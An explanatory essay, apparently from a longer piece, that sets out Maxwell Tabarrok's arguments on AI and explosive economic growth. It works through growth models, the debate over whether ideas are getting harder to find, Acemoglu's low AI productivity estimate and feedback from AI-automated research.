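# Maxwell Tabarrok on AI and explosive economic growth

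## Maxwell Tabarrok and the theory that ideas drive growth

Maxwell Tabarrok is an economist who writes about growth, science policy and artificial intelligence on his blog, Maximum Progress. Harvard University lists him as a PhD candidate in economics. He studied economics and mathematics at the University of Virginia and then, according to his author page at the Foundation for Economic Education, worked as a pre-doctoral researcher at Dartmouth College on subjects including environmental permitting, immigration and metascience, the study of how science works and how to organize it better. In a profile for the Roots of Progress Institute, he traces his interest in the subject to the immense growth since the Industrial Revolution and to the "Great Stagnation", a more recent slowdown that he blames on poor policy choices. Someone who thinks policy slowed growth has less reason to think that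 the world is running short of ideas.

He expects AI to raise growth a great deal, doubts that ideas are inherently getting harder to find, and expects human work to keep its value. Six essays carry most of the argument:

- *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, probably from 2023 or earlier, accepts that each researcher now yields less growth than before and questions the usual explanation. The title is stronger than the essay, which leaves the cause open, and Tabarrok apologized for it in a comment as "hyperbolic".
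- *Fertility as Metascience* (25 November 2023) argues that falling birth rates threaten long-run growth.
- *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, which Tabarrok's Progress Forum page dates to 20 January 2024, takes on the claim that discovery gets harder because each researcher must first learn more.
- *Contra Acemoglu on AI* answers a 2024 working paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicts that AI will add only about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Tabarrok thinks that AI could double productivity growth just by making research rely more on computation. He adds that a feedback loop between research and its results could lead to "singularities", the growth theorist's word for output that heads toward infinity in a finite time.
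- *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (9 January 2025) and its sequel, *What About The Horses?* (6 February 2025), defend the value of human work in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people now do.

### What counts as explosive growth

Economists who discuss AI and growth often define explosive growth by a fixed threshold. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson sets the threshold at more than 30% annual growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and output per person in the richest countries by about 2%.

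An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one that grows 3% a year doubles in 23. At 30% a year, it doubles in a little over two and a half years. In Open Philanthropy's companion post, Davidson describes 30% growth as ten years' worth of improvement in housing, medical care and computers in a single year. Over a decade, 3% growth makes output about a third larger, while 30% growth makes it almost fourteen times as large.

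*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses nearly the same threshold, but requires world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds. If a disaster halved world output and the economy then grew by 40% in a year, that growth would not count as explosive because the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

Only one of the two possibilities in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a singularity, would count as explosive growth, because growth would pass 30% and keep rising. The other, a doubling of productivity growth, would add a percentage point or two a year, which would be historic for a rich country but nowhere near 30%. So a reader can agree with Tabarrok that Acemoglu's estimate is much too low without expecting explosive growth.

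### Why ideas differ from machines

The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with a computer and a spreadsheet program. A computer makes one worker more productive, so equipping a million workers takes a million computers. Somebody has to write the spreadsheet's code only once, and then a million people can use it at the same time. Economists call the computer a rival good and the code a nonrival one.

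It follows that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. It also follows that the economy has what economists call increasing returns, meaning that output can grow by a larger proportion than inputs. A firm can double its output by building a second factory on identical land, with identical machines and as many workers again, and it can reuse the old blueprint for free. If someone also improves the blueprint, output more than doubles.

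Machines alone cannot keep growth going. With the workforce and technology fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before, until, as Davidson puts it, the workers have their hands full. Machines also wear out. In idea-based growth models, sustained growth in living standards comes from research.

Paul Romer put this into a model in 1990 and later received a Nobel Prize for the work. Its core is an idea production function, an equation that says how much new technology a given research effort yields:

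growth rate of A = c × R

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers), and c is a constant that converts research effort into ideas. Tabarrok gives the example of an economy in which a million researchers produce growth of 1% a year. Growth stays at 1% for as long as they keep working, and adding a second million would raise it permanently to 2%. He compares the model to a car that gains 1% in speed every hour on a constant supply of fuel.

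If Romer's equation were right, growth should have sped up as the number of researchers rose. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that research effort rose steeply without any such acceleration.

### The equation with diminishing returns

Bloom and colleagues use a more general version of the model. It has two equations, one for ideas and one for output:

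growth rate of A = c × R^δ × A^(−β)

output = A^σ × L

L is the number of workers who make goods rather than do research. The three exponents carry the argument:

- δ (delta) is the return to adding researchers. (Jones writes it as λ.) If δ is 1, twice as many researchers make the stock of ideas grow twice as fast. Tabarrok gives reasons why it might be lower, such as researchers competing for the same grants and repeating each other's work, and reasons why it might be higher, such as specialization.
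- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the equation is Romer's again, apart from δ. If β is 1, then once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same research team produces half the growth it used to. If β is 3, it produces an eighth.
- σ (sigma) is the strength with which ideas raise output. If σ is 1, doubling the stock of ideas doubles output per worker. Tabarrok points out that good ideas do little for growth where culture or regulation keeps people from adopting them.

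"Harder to find" here refers to percentage improvements in technology, and a 1% improvement is a bigger step when technology is already advanced. Jones rewrites the equation to give the absolute amount added to A, which is proportional to A^(1−β). When β is between 0 and 1, this exponent is positive, so science builds on itself and past discoveries help today's researchers, even though percentage gains get harder. Past discoveries make a step of fixed size harder only when β is above 1.

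Now suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n. How fast can ideas grow in the long run? On a steady path the growth rate of A stays constant, so the right-hand side of the first equation has to stay constant too. R^δ pushes it up at the rate δ × n. A^(−β) pulls it down at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel when

steady growth rate of A = δn/β

Output per person then grows at σ times this rate. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research within the model produces the growth, but its long-run rate depends on n, which is set outside the model.

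If δ = 1, β = 3 and n = 4%, ideas grow by 4% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% a year. The value of 3 is Jones's rough figure for the US economy as a whole, assuming δ = 1. After each 1.3% gain in technology, the next gain of the same size takes about 4% more research. The 4% more researchers who arrive that year are just enough to keep technology growing at the same rate.

If the number of researchers stops rising, the growth of ideas in this example drops from 1.3% to about 0.7% after 25 years and to under 0.3% after a century. Technology still improves by about 70% over that century, but it would have nearly quadrupled if growth had stayed at 1.3%. In Romer's model, the same fixed number of researchers would have kept growth at 1.3% indefinitely.

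If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then grows at 4% from there, ideas at first grow twice as fast. The extra growth then wears off, leaving a stock of ideas about 26% larger than it would have been. How quickly it wears off depends on β. Jones considers an economy whose productivity grows by 2% a year but whose steady rate is 1%. With β = 3, growth falls halfway back to 1% in 14 years. With β = 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, that takes 203 years, so the difference between a temporary and a permanent boost hardly matters to anyone alive.

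### Why population matters, and possibly AI

For a while, a country's number of researchers can grow faster than its population if a larger share of its people move into research. That share cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run n is the population growth rate.

This limit has had little effect so far. US income per person has grown 2% a year since the 1950s, and Jones estimates that population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of that. A rising share of people in research supplied 0.7 points, more education 0.5, better use of talent and resources 0.3, and a larger share of people in work 0.2. These last four sources all have ceilings. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and he gets the population figure by assuming that δσ/β equals one third and multiplying it by labor force growth of 1% a year. If the assumption is about right, growth would settle near 0.3%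 a year once the other sources run out.

In *Fertility as Metascience*, Tabarrok argues that people are the driving force in growth models because they can copy ideas almost for free. More education and research raise growth only by changing the share of the population that works on discovery, and "this percentage can only grow to 100". He cites an estimate by Jones that puts long-run US growth about 80% below its recent average. He says that reforming scientific institutions while birth rates collapse is like improving a dam on a river that is running dry.

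The essay is in tension with his doubts about β. Population growth sets the limit on long-run growth only if β is above zero. Under Romer's equation, a constant population could support steady growth forever, although a shrinking one would still end growth. Tabarrok presents the limit as a prediction of the leading models and asks reformers of science to take it seriously, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models' assumptions about β are correct.

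The essay does not discuss AI. One commenter asked why he worried about births when digital people, who could be copied like software, might do the same job. The equation allows for that, since R need not consist of humans. If AI systems can do research, n becomes the growth rate of human and machine effort together, and birth rates no longer limit it. Jones lists this among the ways growth might speed up, and Davidson's case for explosive growth relies on it. Tabarrok comes close to this idea in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, where he describes the last three centuries as a loop in which people create ideas, ideas create resources, and the resources support more people. The research feedback he mentions in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* looks like the same loop with machines taking over part of the work.

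The equation also shows how fast such a loop would have to run. Suppose δ is still 1 and β is still 3, σ is 1, and the number of workers who make goods is fixed. For ideas alone to raise output by 30% a year, research effort would have to grow by a factor of 1.3 cubed, or about 2.2, every year. No human population has ever grown nearly that fast.

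## Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's equation by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers. They call the result research productivity, which would stay constant if Romer were right. They calculated it for the US economy as a whole, and then for computer chips, crops, medicine and individual companies.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. They measured research effort by dividing national investment in intellectual property, most of it research and development (R&D), by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. They found that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth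 fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research every 13 years to keep growth steady.

The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Depending on whose research counts, the multiple is 8 on the most conservative measure and almost 350 for Intel alone. Corn yields grew fairly steadily from 1969 to 2009, while research on better corn seed rose 23-fold. For each published clinical trial on breast cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from about 16 in the mid-1980s to less than one by 2006.

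There are exceptions. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, and for cotton it rose over the whole period if research on pests and weeds is included. But research productivity fell at more than 85% of the publicly traded companies in the sample.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β by comparing how fast research productivity falls with how fast technology advances. For the whole economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year while TFP grows by about 1.5%, so β is a little above 3. For chips, research productivity falls by 7% a year but density grows by 35%, so β is only 0.2. Chips needed so many more researchers because their density grew so much, even though each percentage gain made the next only slightly harder.

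All of this concerns percentage growth. The four economists concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey (2022) write in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* that they would have much less quarrel with a paper of that name. An essay published by the OECD illustrates the difference with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research as a whole stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Because yields started near 100 bushels and ended near 150, growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year. Ideas got harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, but not if progress is measured in bushels. In the model, this is the case β = 1, where a fixed team adds the same absolute amount every year. The example only illustrates the definitions, because research on corn seed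 in particular rose steeply.

### Three explanations for the same numbers

Tabarrok accepts Bloom and colleagues' measurements but disputes their explanation. In *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, he imagines a driver who burns more and more fuel while the car gains speed no faster than before. In this analogy, Bloom and colleagues conclude that the car is harder to accelerate because it is already going fast. But it might instead be climbing a hill, the road might be rougher, or the engine might need repairs. Tabarrok thinks it is premature to choose an explanation before investigating.

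His formal point concerns the model's three exponents. Bloom and colleagues set δ (the return to adding researchers) and σ (the strength with which ideas raise output) to 1, which leaves β to explain the whole gap between research and growth. Tabarrok notes that infinitely many other combinations fit as well. On a steady path, productivity grows at σδ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.5%, so β/(δσ) has to be about 3. The data do not determine the three exponents separately:

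| β | δ | σ | Yearly growth of ideas | Yearly growth of productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4.3% | 1.4% |

With β = 3, ideas get harder to find very quickly. Once technology has doubled, the same team adds only a quarter as much to it in absolute terms. With δ = 1/3, the same team still adds as much as before, but extra researchers contribute so little that doubling the flow of ideas takes eight times as many. With σ = 1/3, researchers produce ideas three times as fast as in the other two cases, but each idea raises output less.

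Better data could distinguish between values of δ. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, growth would at first double when δ = 1 but rise by only 26% when δ = 1/3. But the versions of the model in the top and bottom rows predict the same output in every year, so telling them apart would require counting ideas directly.

Bloom and colleagues defend their choice of δ = 1. Their measure weights researchers by pay, so less talented recruits already count as less than a full researcher. They also expect duplicated work to matter less when research expands gradually, and they note that economists disagree about the value of δ, which some think could be above 1. With δ = 3/4, they still find that research productivity for the whole economy falls by 4.1% a year. This makes the decline hard to dismiss, but it does not show that β is 3.

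Tabarrok's argument does not reduce β to zero either. If β is zero, something else must have got steadily worse, or growth would have sped up. The constant c, which converts research effort into ideas, would have had to fall 41-fold since the 1930s if δ = 1, or about fivefold if δ = 1/3. Tabarrok later conceded in *Against the Burden of Knowledge* that his first post only proves that something is getting harder "And We Aren't Sure What".

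### The burden of knowledge

*Against the Burden of Knowledge* tries to rule out one of the main reasons β might be large. Researchers who have more to learn must either study longer or specialize more narrowly and work in teams.

Tabarrok grants that a good deal of evidence fits this. Journal authors are getting older, and Nobel laureates are doing their best work later in life. More papers and patents come from large teams. Researchers and inventors contribute to several fields less often than they used to, and gain less when they do.

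Tabarrok replies that progress often makes old knowledge unnecessary. For centuries, astronomers put the Earth at the center and explained the planets' apparent backward motion with epicycles, small loops added to their orbits. Improving these models took a lifetime of study. Copernicus put the sun at the center. The simplest form of his model made worse predictions, but astronomers could improve it by replacing circles with ellipses, which Tabarrok argues required no knowledge of the old epicycles. The example shows that the burden of knowledge can fall, but not how often it does. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and a field that starts afresh once in several centuries has plenty of time to build up a new burden.

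Tools also let people benefit from knowledge without learning it. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without studying its engineering, and a biologist can use an electron microscope she could never build. Tabarrok concludes that specialization speeds up discovery, because people trade for the results of knowledge they do not have. This works well for the people who use a tool, but somebody still has to improve it. The engineers who design better laptop chips belong to the group that had to grow 18-fold.

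Tabarrok attributes the remaining trends (older authors, larger teams and narrower fields) to the decay of academic institutions. Closed networks of grant applicants and reviewers favor the same cohort as it ages. Cautious funders prefer incremental, labor-intensive projects. Universities put more and more hurdles in front of young researchers. If he is right, reform could reverse these trends, whereas a true burden of knowledge would be an unavoidable consequence of progress.

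This alternative is reasonable, but Tabarrok calls the decay "obvious to anyone who looks" without measuring it. It would have to be severe to explain a fivefold loss of research productivity, let alone a 41-fold one. The trends also extend well beyond universities. Patents have larger teams too, and Bloom and colleagues' chip figures come from about 40 companies that make semiconductors or the equipment for them. The decline is also not limited to the United States. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that applied the same method to other countries.

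Bad universities could still harm companies indirectly, by supplying them with less basic science. Bloom and colleagues list cuts in basic research as a possible cause, along with "defensive" R&D, which established companies do to protect their market position. Tabarrok has no evidence on how much of the decline either would explain. His essay makes it reasonable to doubt that the burden of knowledge explains the entire decline, but does not justify his conclusion that it is unlikely to explain a significant part.

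### What if new fields keep opening?

In a comment on his first post, Tabarrok suggested that Bloom and colleagues could be right about each technology but wrong about research as a whole. Returns can fall within each field but stay constant overall if people keep finding new fields. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy had become very hard to improve, but Copernicus gave astronomers new problems that were easy to solve.

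Tabarrok already accepts that returns fall within fields, so the figures for chips, corn and cancer are not evidence against this argument. Bloom and colleagues collected them in response to some economists' claim that a growing economy spreads its research over more and more products, so that the effort on each stays the same. Falling returns within single technologies count against that claim.

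The figures for the whole economy are a better answer to Tabarrok because they include growth from any field, whether steam engines, semiconductors or gene editing. If new fields had fully made up for exhausted ones, 23 times as much research would have brought much faster growth, but it did not.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that looking for new products could still be as productive as ever, if all of the extra research went into improving existing products and the number of people looking for new ones stayed the same. They think this unlikely, because no growth model they know of predicts it for an economy with a growing population. If funders are as cautious as Tabarrok says, that would be one reason for it to happen, although he does not make this connection.

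### Counting ideas directly

The economy-wide answer still relies on TFP growth to measure new ideas, so it cannot distinguish a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) count patents instead. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, which let them study separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

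Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose by about 50%. Earlier studies had found a decline. Fort and colleagues also find one among publicly traded companies, but it disappears when they include private firms. They also count breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell, but ended higher than they began. This looks much like Tabarrok's account of new fields opening up and then maturing.

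In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10% got about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase produced 4.6% more. So additional research has become more productive, though returns still diminish. If the same is roughly true of the whole economy, δ is well below 1 and Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β is too high. But the figure for single firms can't be applied directly to the whole economy, because firms duplicate each other's work and also learn from it.

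In the model, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β) when δ = 1. With β = 3, this number should have fallen steeply as patents accumulated, but it rose. It should have risen as fast as the total stock of patents if β were 0. If that stock tripled, for example, a 1.5-fold rise in new ideas per researcher would put β at about 0.6. At that value, percentage gains would still be getting harder, though far more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimate, and past discoveries would on balance help researchers.

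The strength of this evidence depends on how well patents measure ideas. Many inventions are never patented, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented inventions might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. Their data also start too late to cover the roughly fivefold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues estimate took place between the 1930s and the 1960s.

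A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk used an earlier version of the patent study to argue that ideas might just be harder to sell. That version found that breakthroughs per dollar had risen threefold and that the stock market valued the average patent less than before. The article's explanation is that markets no longer move business toward the best firms. Suppose one firm produces 100 units per worker and another produces 200. If each employs half the workers, the average is 150. If the weaker firm's share of workers grows to 60%, the average falls to 140, although neither firm has become less productive.

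Asterisk cites Ryan Decker and colleagues (2017), who found that the average American firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, while less productive firms have gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates (2020), who attribute almost all of a related decline in competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. According to the article, nobody knows why this happened, but possible causes include market power, regulation and finance.

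The 2026 version of the patent study only partly supports this account. In the late 1970s, when a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms had regardless of their own patents declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, but they have not tested this.

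These results support the view in Tabarrok's first essay that Bloom and colleagues were too quick to blame the supply of ideas. They give less support to his second essay, because if decaying institutions had made research much less productive, patents per dollar should have fallen. The study covers firms, so university science could still have decayed, but any such damage does not show up in the firms' patents.

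One can also accept much of this and still think that ideas are getting harder to find. The post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. On this view, the balance explains only part of the slowdown of the last 50 years. Growth sped up over most of history, so people's ability to find ideas must usually have improved faster than ideas got harder to find.

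The remedy for slow growth depends on which explanation is correct. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the research institute where Goldschlag works, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, growth needs more researchers, human or artificial. If ideas are plentiful and something else is holding growth back, adding researchers will do less.

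## Could AI that does research make growth explode?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely, partly because only some count research done by AI. Acemoglu leaves it out. He adds up what firms save by using AI for work that people do now, and gets a total of well under 1% over ten years.

### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), the published version of the paper Tabarrok answered, treats the economy as a long list of tasks. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in TFP equals the share of the economy AI affects times the average cost saving there. For example, if AI makes a tenth of the economy's work 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 1%.

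He takes his numbers from other studies:

- About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23% of those. 20% × 23% = 4.6% of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output.
- In experiments, AI made workers about 30% more productive, and labor makes up about half of costs. 30% × 50% = a cost saving of 15%.
- 4.6% × 15% = about 0.7% of TFP over ten years.

Acemoglu's unrounded estimate is at most 0.66%, or 0.064% a year. His estimate has changed little since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term. Acemoglu thinks most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks that don't represent the economy.

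The result depends heavily on the estimates used. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with newer studies, and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. If firms could profitably automate every task on Acemoglu's exposed list, his total would rise from 0.7% to 3%. But no plausible estimates produce explosive growth in this calculation. Even if AI halved the cost of everything within a decade, output from the same resources would double, growing about 7% a year, and that growth would stop once firms had made the savings.

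### What Tabarrok would add

Tabarrok doesn't object to the multiplication, which he prefers to the guesswork behind many AI predictions. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he says Acemoglu's paper would be "pretty good" if its title referred only to the savings from machines taking over human tasks. He objects that it claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the largest parts.

Acemoglu leaves out better machines for work that machines already do, because he says generative AI affects different tasks from earlier digital technology. Tabarrok replies that transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, also help to train robots, drive cars and catch credit card fraud. He credits this kind of improvement with most of the growth of the second industrial revolution, when electricity, machine tools and Bessemer steel made mechanized work more efficient.

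New tasks, such as programming after the invention of computers, are also missing. Acemoglu acknowledges in his paper that new tasks can matter more than savings on existing ones, but he quantifies only harmful ones, such as misinformation and manipulative advertising. He estimates that these could add 2% to GDP while making people 0.72% worse off. Tabarrok sees no evidence that bad new tasks will outweigh good ones. The two may be closer here than the essay suggests, since Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that new tasks are how AI could really complement workers, but they disagree about whether to count on such tasks.

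The last omission is AI-driven scientific research, which Acemoglu thinks is unlikely to produce large advances within ten years. Tabarrok thinks this is probably the most important channel, because feedback between research and its results "can quickly lead to singularities".

He also objects to treating AI's abilities as fixed. The experiments and exposure estimates date from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Tabarrok asks how many estimates from 2018 would have listed graphic design or creative writing, which were among the most exposed occupations a few years later. This objection weakens Acemoglu's estimate the most, because better models raise every input to it. The omitted channels are another reason to think the total is too low, but Tabarrok quantifies only one of them.

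### Where the doubling comes from

Tabarrok's claim that more computation in research could double productivity growth matches a result in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022). They note that a country cannot quickly increase its number of scientists but can buy more computers whenever its output rises. The more research depends on computers, the more of each gain in output goes back into research.

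To measure this dependence, they collected 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated the contributions of computing power and researchers' skill to progress on two computer vision tasks. They conclude that a firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as US research in science and engineering. At universities, equipment and software make up only about 6% of research spending in those fields. If deep learning spread to all research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

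Write κ (kappa) for the returns to adding research equipment, as δ is for researchers. If n is population growth, their model gives

steady growth rate of A = (δ + κ)n / (β − κ)

Without equipment, κ is zero and the expression reduces to δn/β, as in the simpler model. Equipment raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom, because faster growth funds more equipment.

In an illustration, Besiroglu and his co-authors set β at 0.5 and δ at 0.4. With those values, growth nearly doubles when equipment's share of research costs rises from 6% to 30%. With β = 3 and δ = 1, closer to Bloom and colleagues' estimates, the same change raises growth by only about half. If computers also replace part of what scientists contribute, so that δ falls by as much as κ rises, growth rises by about 27% with the low β and 10% with the high one. The claim that growth "could double" therefore depends on ideas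 getting harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues think. Tabarrok already believes that, but the estimate also extends results from two computer vision tasks to all of science.

### What the productivity data show

US data do not yet show which of these forecasts is right. The St. Louis Fed's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) puts TFP growth at 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Nobody could detect an effect of 0.06 percentage points a year among swings of that size. A large effect should be easier to see, but TFP growth slowed in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew by 2.6% that year, but 1.7 percentage points of this came from using more labor and capital.

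The 2026 figures are stronger, though they measure output per hour of work, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For that quarter alone, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualized rate of 3.6%. That figure could still be revised up, since a later estimate put the quarter's GDP growth at 4.3%, according to Brown's (2026) *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

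The St. Louis Fed reports in *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But Federal Reserve staff who studied the whole economy, mostly in June 2026, found that AI has had only a small effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

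All this is consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with a much higher one in which the gains come later. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". He doubts that AGI is near, whereas the case for explosive growth assumes that it arrives.

### The case for explosion

Davidson's 2021 report and *Explosive growth from AI automation* both consider AI that can replace human workers across most of the economy. Machines alone run into diminishing returns because output cannot buy more people to use them. Output could, however, be spent on producing more AI workers. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would then double output, and new ideas would increase it further.

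The 2023 paper adds that an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human population, and that automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a jump in output. It considers nine objections, including regulation and the physical limits to growth, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still calls explosive growth only plausible and warns against high confidence. Davidson also considered it plausible this century.

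Tabarrok does not say in his remark about singularities how strong the feedback has to be. The two calculations below use the equations for ideas and output to work out the required strength. They do not come from his essays or the works just described.

### If AI only does research

Suppose that people still make all the goods and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers. Human researchers' pay rises as the economy gets richer, so a fixed share of output keeps hiring about the same number of them. If an AI researcher costs the same amount of output every year, research effort instead grows in step with output. Output is A^σ × L and the workforce L is constant, so R is proportional to A^σ. The idea production function becomes

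growth rate of A = constant × A^(δσ − β)

Growth speeds up as technology improves only if δσ is greater than β. In US data, β/(δσ) is about 3, so growth slows down. If β is 3 and δ and σ are both 1, growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate each time technology doubles. Acceleration is slightly easier if firms can buy more ordinary machines as they get richer. If capital earns a third of income, the ratio then has to be below 1.5 rather than below 1, but 1.5 is still only half the measured value.

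Even so, AI could cause a temporary boom. With the same values, a sudden 21-fold increase in research effort would raise technology growth from 1.4% a year to about 30%. But that rate would halve within two years, even though rising output would keep funding more AI researchers.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the individual values of β, δ and σ, because every combination that fits the data has the same ratio. The patent evidence doesn't change it either, because if ideas are plentiful but do little for output, σ is low and each new idea funds fewer extra AI researchers.

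Tabarrok's doubts would matter if much of the drag came from decay that people can reverse. Bloom and colleagues attribute the entire 5% yearly fall in research productivity to β. If failing institutions caused part of it, the true β is lower. TFP grows by about 1.5% a year, so a β below 1 would explain less than 1.5 points of the yearly fall (again with δ and σ at 1). For β to be below 1, decay would have to account for more than two thirds of the decline. AI research would also have to escape that decay.

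### If AI also makes the goods

Now suppose that AI does the production work as well. K is the stock of AI workers and machines, and output can buy more of both:

output = A^σ × K

If the economy invests a share s of its output and nothing wears out, then

growth rate of K = s × A^σ

The equation no longer includes the limited workforce. Better technology now raises the growth rate of K, not just its level. A larger K includes more AI researchers, who improve technology further, so growth keeps accelerating as long as they find new ideas. A high β slows the acceleration, but no finite β prevents it.

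The exponents do affect the timing. Suppose K grows by 10% a year at the start, and a fixed share of it does research. On the path where the growth rates of ideas and machines rise in proportion, ideas grow δ/(β + σ) times as fast as K. The time until growth has doubled is then 5 × (β + σ)/(δσ) years:

| β | δ | σ | Years until growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
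| 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 30 |

Each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. Only the bottom two rows fit the past US data. Explaining those data with δ instead of β, as Tabarrok's argument allows, delays the acceleration by ten years, because extra AI researchers then contribute less. If ideas do not get harder to find and δ is 1, growth doubles in five years.

Growth could pass 30% a year even without new ideas, if AI workers and machines could double their own number every two and a half years. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the research, similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own. They find that automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough by itself.

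### Faster feedback inside the AI industry

The calculation for AI that only does research treats the economy as a single industry in which ideas get harder to find at the average rate, but some industries are far from average. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only 0.2 with δ at 1. If AI did all the research on chips, and better chips made it possible to run proportionally more AI researchers, the exponent would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so chip progress would accelerate. This assumes that AI could replace everything that goes into chip research, including laboratories and test production.

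Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production may rank highest partly because building another factory does not require a new idea. These odds are for AI progress, which could accelerate for some time before world output did.

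In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link the two. In their model, progress in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every industry. Growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. The single-industry calculation includes only the feedback through output, so it can miss an explosion that begins in software or chips and spreads.

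They also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. Acemoglu expects AI to automate a similar share of tasks in the near term, and he calculates that this would raise productivity by about half a percent. Most of the difference therefore comes from the simulation's assumption that AI can do software research entirely by itself.

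Even then, the speed depends on how well many AI researchers can work at once. A company could run a million copies of the same system, but they might all try the same ideas or wait for the same experiment to finish, which would mean a low δ in the model.

People may also have to check the results. Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, argues in the Taipei Times that AI saves time only if checking its output takes less time than the AI saved. He expects the largest gains where errors do little harm and results are easy to test. Software with clear pass-or-fail tests fits that description better than a new drug, which needs years of trials. If every discovery needed a human check, the number of qualified people would again limit research, however many AI researchers there were.

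## What could hold growth back, and what would people still be paid for?

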